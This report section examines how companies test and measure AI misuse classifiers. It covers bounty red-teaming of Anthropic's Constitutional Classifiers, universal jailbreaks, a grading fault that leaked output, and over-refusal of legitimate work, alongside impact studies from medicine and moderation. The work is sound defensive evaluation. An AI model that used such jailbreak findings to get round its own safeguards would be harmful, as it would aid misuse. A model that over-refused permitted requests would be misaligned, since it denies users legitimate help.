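In an adversarial test, often called red-teaming, people try to get harmful answers past the safeguards and report how they did it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could run one. The table combines its advice with lessons from Anthropic's tests.

| What to specify | A reasonable choice | What can go wrong otherwise |
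|---|---|---|
| Skill | Contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, plus a public bounty | The test measures how long beginners take |
| Access | At least what a misuser would have, including descriptions of the safeguards, other AI models and methods for sale | Misusers know things that the testers did not |
| Time | Weeks for the best testers, with hours recorded for each person | Many short attempts pass for a thorough search |
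| Reward | Payment for each success, and no shares in the company | Testers give up early or profit from a launch |
| Success | Detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful questions | Vague answers count as a break |
| Severity | How many of the questions one method answers, and how fully | One lucky answer counts as much as a method that always works |

The most severe result is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. An untrained person trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a method that works only occasionally would be much less useful to them.

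To judge how detailed a tester's answer is, Anthropic collects answers from a model without safeguards and lists the key facts they usually contain. A language model then counts how many of those facts appear in the tester's answer. The answer normally passes if it scores at least half as well as the unguarded model. Detail matters because attacks often make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

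### The prototype of 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 were active. The testers tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They spent more than 3,000 hours, and the best estimate is 4,720. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

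The search was substantial, but Anthropic paid only $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. A skilled tester who expected to fail had little financial reason to continue.

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading instead of getting past the classifiers. One report seemed to answer everything, but this was because a software fault let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier. Someone misusing the system would still have benefited, so the test needs to cover the whole system, and Anthropic now treats such faults as vulnerabilities.

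The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a practical version with a smaller model, new thresholds and rules that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system refused over 95% of synthetic attacks with it and 14% without it.

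The paper has strong evidence that its prototype was robust, because people attacked it, but the prototype refused too much for a company to use. The evidence for the practical version is weaker, because it was tested only on synthetic attacks. The 95% figure may also be slightly high, because the researchers chose the thresholds partly by how many attacks in their own collection the classifiers caught.

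In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, but only on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

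The demonstration was easier for participants than real misuse would be. An automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have responded to the attacks.

### Evidence belongs to a version

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes the case for the classifiers that the company deployed that May. It warns that the large human tests covered earlier versions, and there is "no guarantee" that the deployed system is as robust. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives.

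Anthropic compared the versions by replaying attacks that had succeeded against an early system. The release candidate stopped 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This is good evidence that the new classifiers had not lost the old protection, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because the people who wrote the old ones were looking for gaps in a different classifier. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their classifier to a limited set of cases.

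Quick repairs complicate this testing because they create new versions of the classifier that no human tester has attacked. For example, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier human tests by date and trained a classifier on variations of the first half. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour, and evaluation took another hour or two. But the false positive rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

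A company can't repeat thousands of hours of human testing after every fix, but it could replay all known attacks on each new version, recheck the false positive rate, and keep a bounty open on the deployed version. It needs new human testing when it introduces a new model, product or form of access, because the old results may no longer apply. Anthropic reconsiders its safeguards at those points and at least once a year.

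### The successor of 2026

Constitutional Classifiers++ filled the main gap in the 2025 evidence because the human testing and the silent run covered the same system. That system had a flag rate of 0.05% and went through an estimated 1,736 hours of human testing. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a serious weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, on the assumption that weaknesses turn up independently.

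| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one weakness is too few to show that it is better than the others. If its true rate were the same as the oldest system's, testers would still have found at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The conditions also changed between tests. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers practice questions, and paired the classifiers with different Claude models.

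Counting attempts can also mislead. Testers made about 114 attempts an hour against the final system, so many were probably automated or only slightly different from each other. A tester who sends ten near-copies of each failed prompt makes the classifier look ten times as robust per attempt. Counting hours can mislead too, because the total depends on whose time is included. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours for the public demonstration excludes people who never got past a question, and the total exceeds 10,000 when everyone is included.

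### What "none found" supports

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. How reassuring this is depends on how likely participants were to find one if it existed. If they all tried similar attacks, their failure is good evidence that attacks of that kind don't produce a universal jailbreak, but a different kind still could.

As with harmful items in external validation, dividing three by the number of hours searched without a discovery gives a rough upper limit on the discovery rate for similar searchers. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the limit after 1,736 hours without one is about one discovery per 580 hours. At that rate, misusers who spent a combined 10,000 hours searching would find about 17 universal jailbreaks, and one posted online could be enough to help everyone else. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot establish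 that.

Hours spread over many people may not add up in this way either. Each of the four people who answered every question in the public demonstration needed at least 33 hours. The prototype's testers spent about 26 hours each on average, so some may have stopped before they could have succeeded. A test report should therefore give the number of people who persisted for a long time as well as the total hours.

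Tests of the two-stage cascade gave different results depending on how capable the attackers were. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, and Cunningham and colleagues present this version as production-grade in a conference abstract. But according to a footnote in the full paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

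The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, though, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This improvement may not last, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

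### From test results to a safety case

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The guidance also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review the developer's. It lets the developer decide how robust the safeguards need to be.

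A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen level. They convert the effort needed to evade safeguards into an estimate of that harm:

$$\text{yearly harm} = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

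Here $a$ is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, $D$ the expected damage if one succeeds, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long they keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The added risk is the result with the guarded assistant minus the result with no assistant. In the model, safeguards work by delaying people, so $p(t)$ reaches each level later.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice needs 60 days with an unguarded model to reach a 10% chance of success. If getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice needs 150 days. If 40% of novices would persist for 60 days but only 5% for 150, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 10% chance by a factor of eight.

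Account bans complicate the measurement, because testers who are repeatedly banned have little time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have been banned and adding to the total the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

A universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay for everyone who learned of it. Clymer and colleagues simulated this, and with their example settings the risk took three months to cross the chosen level. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk crossed that level. The argument fails for harms that need only a few answers or a few days. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so trained chemists and well-funded groups would require a separate argument.

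The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that measurable thresholds make release decisions more transparent. Anthropic's safeguards report is more qualitative, on the grounds that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe. It argues that the safeguards significantly obstruct the most likely paths to harm, and predicts that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

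Anthropic has a point about the numbers, because Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from expert judgement. But a critic can change one parameter and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is much harder with a phrase like "significant obstacles".

### Part of external validation or a gate of its own

Adversarial testing could reasonably be part of external validation. The AI Security Institute puts red-teaming in the same step as tests on existing datasets, and attackers are another population on which to test a frozen classifier. Requiring the same version to pass both kinds of test would stop a company from combining the robustness of one version with the low refusal rate of another. A classifier that blocked everything would easily pass an adversarial test, and the 2025 prototype had this problem to a lesser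 degree.

External validation and adversarial testing measure different things. External validation estimates error rates from a representative sample, and nobody can draw a representative sample of attacks that people have not invented yet. Adversarial testing estimates how much effort evasion takes, needs different skills, and goes out of date sooner. If the two results were combined into one score, good sensitivity on thousands of ordinary cases could hide a single method that defeats the classifier every time. Some classifiers, such as one that only sorts spam for later review, may not need a large adversarial test.

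A separate gate therefore seems better for any classifier that blocks serious misuse, as long as the same version and threshold pass both gates. The company could require, for example, that testers find no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, with at least 20 specialists each spending 40 hours or more. Even after that result, testers of the same skill could still find one every 670 hours on average, which may be too often if a single success could be catastrophic.

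## Third gate: measuring the effect of the classifier in use

A classifier that has passed the earlier tests is accurate on real traffic and hard to evade, but accuracy is a poor guide to whether harm falls once the company acts on its flags. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital of a sepsis alert with an AUC of 0.93. Among 574 patients with sepsis, the alert cut the median time between triage and antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46.

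The same review covers a trial in which a much weaker model seems to have achieved more. Researchers randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis, and for one group a flag in the record also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised study of the Epic score with the same outcome, so the flag was apparently that score, which did so badly at Michigan. The pharmacist may have mattered more than the score, and the Thai hospital was already so fast that it had little room to improve. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much good a model does.

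Only an impact study with a comparison group can measure the effect of a classifier in use, and such studies are scarce even in medicine. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of emergency sepsis alerts, only three of which measured effects on care or patients. In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) found ten studies of machine-learning tools in nursing that met their standard for causal evidence. Some of the results were good, and several were null or imprecise. They stress that an impact study evaluates the model together with the workflow around it. For a safety classifier, that workflow includes the notice the user sees, the weaker model that answers instead and the people who review flags. A company that changes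 any of these may get a different effect from the same classifier.

### Why an accurate classifier may do no good

Staff may ignore the classifier's flags or review them too late. Epic's first sepsis model had this problem because it raised so many false alerts, but correct flags can also pile up. If reviewers are three weeks behind, they see a harmful answer three weeks after the user received it.

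Reviewers may also trust the flags too much. Suppose they read 1,000 flagged conversations, 100 of them harmful. Reviewers who judge each one independently confirm 90 of the harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 2% of the other 900, or 18. If the flag makes them suspicious enough to confirm 10% of the harmless ones, they wrongly confirm 90, and half of the users they act against are innocent. These extra confirmations also raise the classifier's apparent PPV from 10.8% to 18%. The company can measure this deference by adding conversations it knows to be harmless to the queue, marked as flagged.

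A misuser whose request is blocked can rephrase it, open a new account or try another company's model. If the other model helps equally well, the harm has only moved, but the first company sees the same drop in misuse in its logs as if the person had given up.

Legitimate users may also lose more than the false positive rate suggests. A wrongful block that delays a student by thirty seconds counts the same as one that ends a virologist's project. Some users will stop asking about a subject altogether, and the rate does not include the questions they never send.

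### Outcomes on both sides

| Outcome | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that reach users | Independent labels for conversations from both groups | How much damage each reply could do |
| Harmful tasks completed | Follow linked accounts for a month after a block | People who split a task across unlinked accounts |
| Displaced harm | Count retries from new accounts; send blocked requests to other public models and see which ones answer | Models that people run on their own computers |
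| Legitimate work lost | Abandoned tasks, time to finish, cancelled subscriptions | Questions that users no longer ask |
| Reviewers' work | Hours spent, and delay before anyone acts | Harm in conversations that nobody had time to read |

Displacement, where people get the blocked help another way, can remove most of a filter's benefit. Suppose a filter blocks 100 harmful requests. In 40 cases the person succeeds by rephrasing, and in another 30 a different model gives the same help. The filter then prevents only 30 harms. Testing the blocked requests on other models gives an upper limit for displacement to those models, since not everyone who could switch will do so.

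Before the study starts, the company should set one pass mark for the reduction in harmful replies and another for the effect on legitimate users. It might require the classifier to cut harmful replies by at least 30% while raising the share of abandoned legitimate tasks by no more than 0.1 percentage points. It also needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the classifier under test, because otherwise users who learn to word their requests to evade the classifier would appear to have stopped making harmful ones.

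### Before and after

The simplest design compares the weeks before the company switches the classifier on with the weeks after. Boussina and colleagues did this for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that alerts nurses to possible sepsis, in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. They compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 points. The published effect is larger, at 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), because a statistical model of earlier trends predicted that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on that predicted rise. The prediction may well be right, but the study had no comparison hospitals over the same months, so nobody can check it. Mortality fell significantly in only one of the two departments, and the study did not look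 at harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

The number of sepsis cases also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alerts led doctors to look for infection in less ill patients, the extra mild cases would lower the mortality rate without saving anyone. The patients' median severity was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. A safety classifier could distort its own results similarly. If honest users respond to blocks by splitting one task into several conversations, the share of harmful conversations falls without any reduction in harm.

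Existing trends are the other main problem. *Digital innovation in healthcare* covers sepsis screening tools in British hospitals, with records for 718,000 patients from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced the tools. Once the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three hospital groups that had introduced a tool. AI products change much faster than hospitals, and developers often release a new filter together with a new model. A before-and-after comparison then cannot separate their effects.

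Comparing the flags that staff acted on with the flags they ignored is not a reliable way to measure a classifier's effect. A large study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, made this comparison and found faster treatment where clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, object that the study had no group of patients without the alert. Clinicians probably confirm alerts sooner for patients who are obviously ill, and they would have treated those patients quickly anyway. Reviewers of flagged misuse likewise act first on the most blatant cases.

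### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, every group eventually gets the classifier, but the order is random. At each step, evaluators can compare the groups that have it with those still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. It suits software because companies often release features in stages anyway and only have to randomise the order.

The largest example here is SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, divided 45 wards into nine sets of five. The alert ran silently in every ward for the first two months, then became visible in one more set every two months. It was a simple rule that used breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

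Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

The adjusted and unadjusted results differ so much partly because the trial ran during the pandemic. More wards had visible alerts in the later months, when there were also more covid patients, so 11.8% of patients in the alert group had covid at admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Staggered trials always need some adjustment for time because the treated share grows over the trial. The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but its accuracy depends on the statistical model.

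SCREEN also shows why a trial should look for side effects. Patients in the alert group had 30% higher odds of a new *C. difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. But they had fewer new infections with drug-resistant bacteria. Nurses acknowledged alerts for only 73% of the patients who triggered one in the alert group. They also did so for 12% in the silent group, probably because patients moved between wards. This mixing of the groups would make any real effect look smaller.

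*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a staggered trial of a machine-learning alert in four children's emergency departments. About 39% of children got antibiotics and fluids in time, with or without the alert, according to the medical podcast PACUPod. But the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.61 to 1.88, so the alert could have lowered that share to about 28% or raised it to about 55%. The trial was too small to show that the alert has no effect.

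### Randomising users

Randomising users keeps most changes over time from biasing the comparison, because both groups experience the same news events and model updates. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports such a trial, which ran on Twitter for six weeks in early 2021. Before posting a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, half of the 219,052 users saw a prompt to review it. They could then edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The other half never saw the prompts.

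Before the trial, human raters judged 95% of the replies the classifier flagged to be toxic. Yet users with the prompts sent only 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 compared with 6.20 for users without them. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original. Users also became more likely to send a reply unchanged as they saw more prompts. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

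Even the 6.4% reduction may be slightly overstated, because Katsaros and colleagues counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts. In the sample of revisions, 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If all such replies scored below the classifier's threshold, they would account for about a fifth of the reduction. That estimate excludes users who later used asterisks in their first drafts.

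### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations ends with a harmful reply, and the company wants to detect a fall to half that rate. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations in each group, $p_1$ the rate without the filter and $p_2$ the rate with it. With $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.00005$, the answer is about 470,000. The unfiltered group would then contain about 47 harmful conversations and the filtered group about 24.

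The formula treats conversations as independent, but a few users probably account for much of the harm. To allow for this, the company multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

$m$ is the average number of conversations per user, and $\rho$ is the correlation between conversations from the same user. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. It is larger if some users are much more active than others. The same formula applies when the company randomises whole organisations.

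| What the trial should detect | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| Halving from 1 in 10,000, independent conversations | 470,000 |
| The same, with 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 | 1.4 million |
| The same, with 1,000 conversations per organisation and a correlation of 0.01 | 5.2 million |
| A fall of one fifth, independent conversations | 3.5 million |
| Halving, counted by a detector that catches 80% of harm and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 10.4 million |

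A popular product could reach any of these numbers quickly. Finding the harmful conversations is harder. If an automatic detector does all the counting, as in the last row, its false flags obscure the difference between the groups. If people check every flag and discard the wrong ones, the number of independent conversations needed falls from 10.4 million to about 590,000 per group, and they have only about 1,250 flags to read in total.

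That shortcut works only if the detector misses the same share of harm in both groups. Users who disguise their requests to get past the filter may get past the detector too, which would make the filter look more effective than it is. Labelling a random sample of unflagged conversations from each group would reveal a large difference in the share missed, but not a small one.

Harm to legitimate users also takes a large trial to detect. Detecting a rise in the share of abandoned tasks from 5.0% to 5.1% takes about 750,000 independent conversations per group. Over ten million conversations, that small rise would still mean 10,000 more abandoned tasks, compared with 500 fewer harmful replies if the filter halved the rate of harmful replies.

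### When users affect each other

These calculations also assume that one user's treatment does not change another user's outcome. This assumption can fail because a misuser who encounters the filter can open a second account, which may be assigned to the group without a filter.

Suppose 100 people in each group each make one harmful request, and the filter stops 60 of every 100 requests. In the filtered group, 40 requests succeed. Of the 60 people stopped, 40 open new accounts and try again, and random assignment puts 20 of these accounts in each group. All 20 retries succeed in the unfiltered group, for a total of 120 harmful replies. In the filtered group 8 succeed, for a total of 48. The measured reduction is 60%. If everyone had the filter, 40 of every 100 people would succeed at first and 16 of the 40 who retried would succeed later, for a total of 56, so the reduction would be only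 44%.

Helpful effects can also spread to other users. In the Twitter trial, people outside the experiment replied to posts that the classifier had flagged. Of their replies to prompted users, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of their replies to the control group. When a benefit spreads to the control group, the trial underestimates that benefit. Jailbreaks can spread too, since if one user finds a jailbreak and posts it, both groups can use it.

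Randomising larger units keeps more of these effects inside one group. A company could link accounts that share a payment card or device and give them all the same treatment, or it could randomise organisations or countries. This requires many more conversations, as the table shows. At 1,000 conversations per organisation, the 5.2 million needed on each side would have to come from more than 5,000 organisations. Randomising larger units also doesn't account for people who move to another company's model.

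### Withholding a filter

Leaving some users without a filter just to measure its effect may be wrong. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) points out that a randomised test of moderation would leave up content that may hurt people, and that malicious users could exploit the gap in moderation.

The objection is strong for severe harms and much weaker where the company doesn't know whether the filter helps. Some trials also leave nobody less protected than before. The company can keep the old filter for everyone and add the new one for a random half of users. It can randomly assign users to have flagged requests either blocked or answered by a weaker model. If it lacks the computing power to protect everyone at once, it can choose the order at random, which is at least as fair as starting with the biggest customers.

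The company could also randomise only the borderline cases, such as those scoring just below the current threshold, where it is unsure whether to act. That would measure the effect of making the filter slightly stricter, which is often the decision it has to make.

### Just above and just below the threshold

With a regression discontinuity design, a company can also estimate the effect of blocking from a threshold it already uses. If the threshold is 0.9, a conversation that scores 0.901 is much like one that scores 0.899, but only the first gets blocked. Any sudden change in later behaviour at the threshold is therefore probably due to the block.

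*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), by Gallo and colleagues, covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The intervention used scores from Epic's deterioration index and lowered the combined risk of a call to the emergency response team, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who summarised the study, notes that mortality did not fall and that the alert was one step in a workflow that brought nurse and doctor together. Early meetings may have replaced some emergency calls, so part of the reduction may reflect a change in how staff responded rather than in how ill the patients became.

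Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement had two thresholds. Above the lower one, Facebook hid the comment from the default view, and above the higher one it deleted the comment and warned the author. The thresholds were not perfectly sharp, because user reports and other systems also affected what happened to a comment. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion:

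$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in later rule-breaking at the threshold}}{\text{change in the chance of deletion at the threshold}}$$

For example, if the chance of deletion jumps from 10% to 90% and later violations fall from 0.30 to 0.22 per user, the effect of a deletion is −0.08 / 0.8 = −0.10, or 0.10 fewer later violations per user.

| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect |
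|---|---|---|
| Violations by first-time offenders in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Comments and posts by first-time offenders in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in threads with 20 comments or fewer | 1.5 | −0.95 |

Deleting comments roughly halved later violations by first-time offenders. These users also commented less at first, but by four weeks that effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the fall in violations persisted. In short threads, deletion also reduced violations by other people, but it had no clear effect on them in longer threads. Hiding comments had no detectable effect anywhere.

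"Violations" here means later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so this study has the same weakness as the Twitter trial. Some users may have learned to phrase threats in ways the systems missed. The comparison also covers only comments near the deletion threshold, so it doesn't show what deletion achieves for the most violent comments, which score far above it. Comments just below the threshold were mostly hidden already, so the study estimates the effect of deletion and a warning compared with hiding.

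This design is less reliable for misuse classifiers because attackers can rephrase a request until it gets through. If they do, the conversations just below the threshold will include many determined misusers and will no longer be similar to those just above it. An unusual cluster of scores just below the threshold would be a warning sign.

Both social media studies predate ChatGPT. Deleting a public comment can stop a quarrel from spreading to other people, but blocking a reply in a private chat can't do this because there are no bystanders. An AI company can therefore learn more from these studies about method than about how large an effect to expect.

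### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Checking that a model stays accurate after launch cannot replace an impact study. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can rank patients better after launch precisely because its use has hurt some of them.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The invented numbers below show the effect, with 100 patients in each group.

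| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse than others. When their treatment is withheld, twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in outcomes between them and other patients has widened.

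The reverse also happens. Suppose a model finds people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works. Their risk falls towards everyone else's, so the model's AUC drops, and a hospital that watches only the AUC might withdraw a model that is saving lives.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has not changed anyone's outcome, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a treatment that either everyone or no one received before launch.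 They recommend randomising which caregivers can use the model and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups of caregivers.

The result applies better to models that predict which accounts will misuse a product than to prompt classifiers, because restricting an account can change how its user behaves. Suppose a company restricts the accounts it considers risky, and honest users among them start rephrasing blocked questions and opening second accounts. Both count as signs of misuse, and the model's predictions then look more accurate, partly because the restrictions produced the behaviour it predicted. A prompt classifier cannot make its own verdict come true in this way, because blocking a prompt does not change whether that prompt was harmful.

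### Harm that has never happened

No trial can measure a reduction in attacks that have never occurred. Suppose that one catastrophic attack would occur every ten years without a filter, and that the filter halves the rate. Detecting this reduction with the same significance level and power as before would take about 470 years of observation with the filter and 470 without. Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence, since they are consistent with a true rate of up to about three attacks a decade.

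The company can instead study parts of the causal chain, such as how much help the filter takes away. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and randomly assign them to work with no AI model, an unguarded one or a guarded one. If the guarded group does no better than the group without AI, the filter removes the advantage for people of that skill level on that task. The volunteers would need time and rewards to look for ways around the filter, or the study would overstate the filter's effect.

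The classifier's effect also depends on whether the same help is available elsewhere. If a model that anyone can download answers the blocked questions equally well, the filter may prevent very little, however accurate it is. What is available can change in a month, so the company has to repeat the check whenever a strong new model comes out.

A company can run a randomised trial to measure how much a classifier hinders legitimate users, even when the classifier covers biological weapons. Researchers whom the company has already vetted can safely work without the classifier, so it could switch the classifier on for a random half of them and compare how much work each half finishes. These researchers are not typical users, and a fair comparison would need many of them, but the trial would provide much better evidence than a count of complaints.

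Cowley and colleagues suggest decision modelling as an intermediate step before a clinical impact study. For catastrophic misuse, it may have to be the last step. The company would combine the measured loss of help, the estimated displacement and the effort needed to evade the filter in a harm model such as the one by Clymer and colleagues, and publish the results under a range of assumptions. It would need to study displacement further only if the decision depended on it, for example if estimates ranged from 30% to 80% and the decision changed at 50%.

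## Monitoring for shift and calibration drift after release

An impact study, like the tests before it, covers one period. Afterwards the traffic, the users and the company's policy keep changing, and the classifier may get worse without anyone noticing, because the harmful conversations it misses don't trigger an error message. The company therefore has to keep measuring after release, mostly without labels, since people can read only a tiny share of the traffic.

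### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Which measure to monitor depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Clinical example | Classifier example | What usually moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | A city hospital takes over rural practices | API customers begin to send long program files | The distribution of scores |
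| The prevalence of harm | Kidney injury becomes rarer among hospital patients | A news event doubles the number of attempts at misuse | PPV and calibration |
| What counts as harm | A new manual redefines autism | The company stops blocking questions about vaccine research | Agreement between verdicts and new labels |

The first and last clinical examples come from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

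When the mix of inputs changes, the classifier's scores can shift within hours, long before anyone has the labels to check whether its verdicts got worse. A new kind of harmless traffic can shift the scores without causing any extra errors. A successful new jailbreak lowers sensitivity with little change in the overall scores, because the classifier gives the harmful prompts low scores like those of ordinary traffic.

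If harm becomes more common but looks the same as before, sensitivity and the false positive rate don't change. In the earlier ten-million-prompt example, a rise from 1,000 harmful prompts to 2,000 would increase the number of flags by only 9%, from 10,949 to 11,898, because most flags are false. PPV would nearly double, from 8.7% to 16%. Reviewers who record how many flags were correct would notice the change before anyone who watched the flag rate.

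A new policy doesn't change the traffic or the scores, but the company at least knows the date of the change if the policy's writers tell the people who run the classifier. Reviewers can also become stricter over months without deciding to. Mixing some previously labelled conversations into their queue would reveal this.

### Calibration drift in hospital models

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but overestimated that risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

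Van Calster and colleagues add that the AUC stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overestimate the risk by about a quarter, and a hospital that tracked only the AUC would not detect the error.

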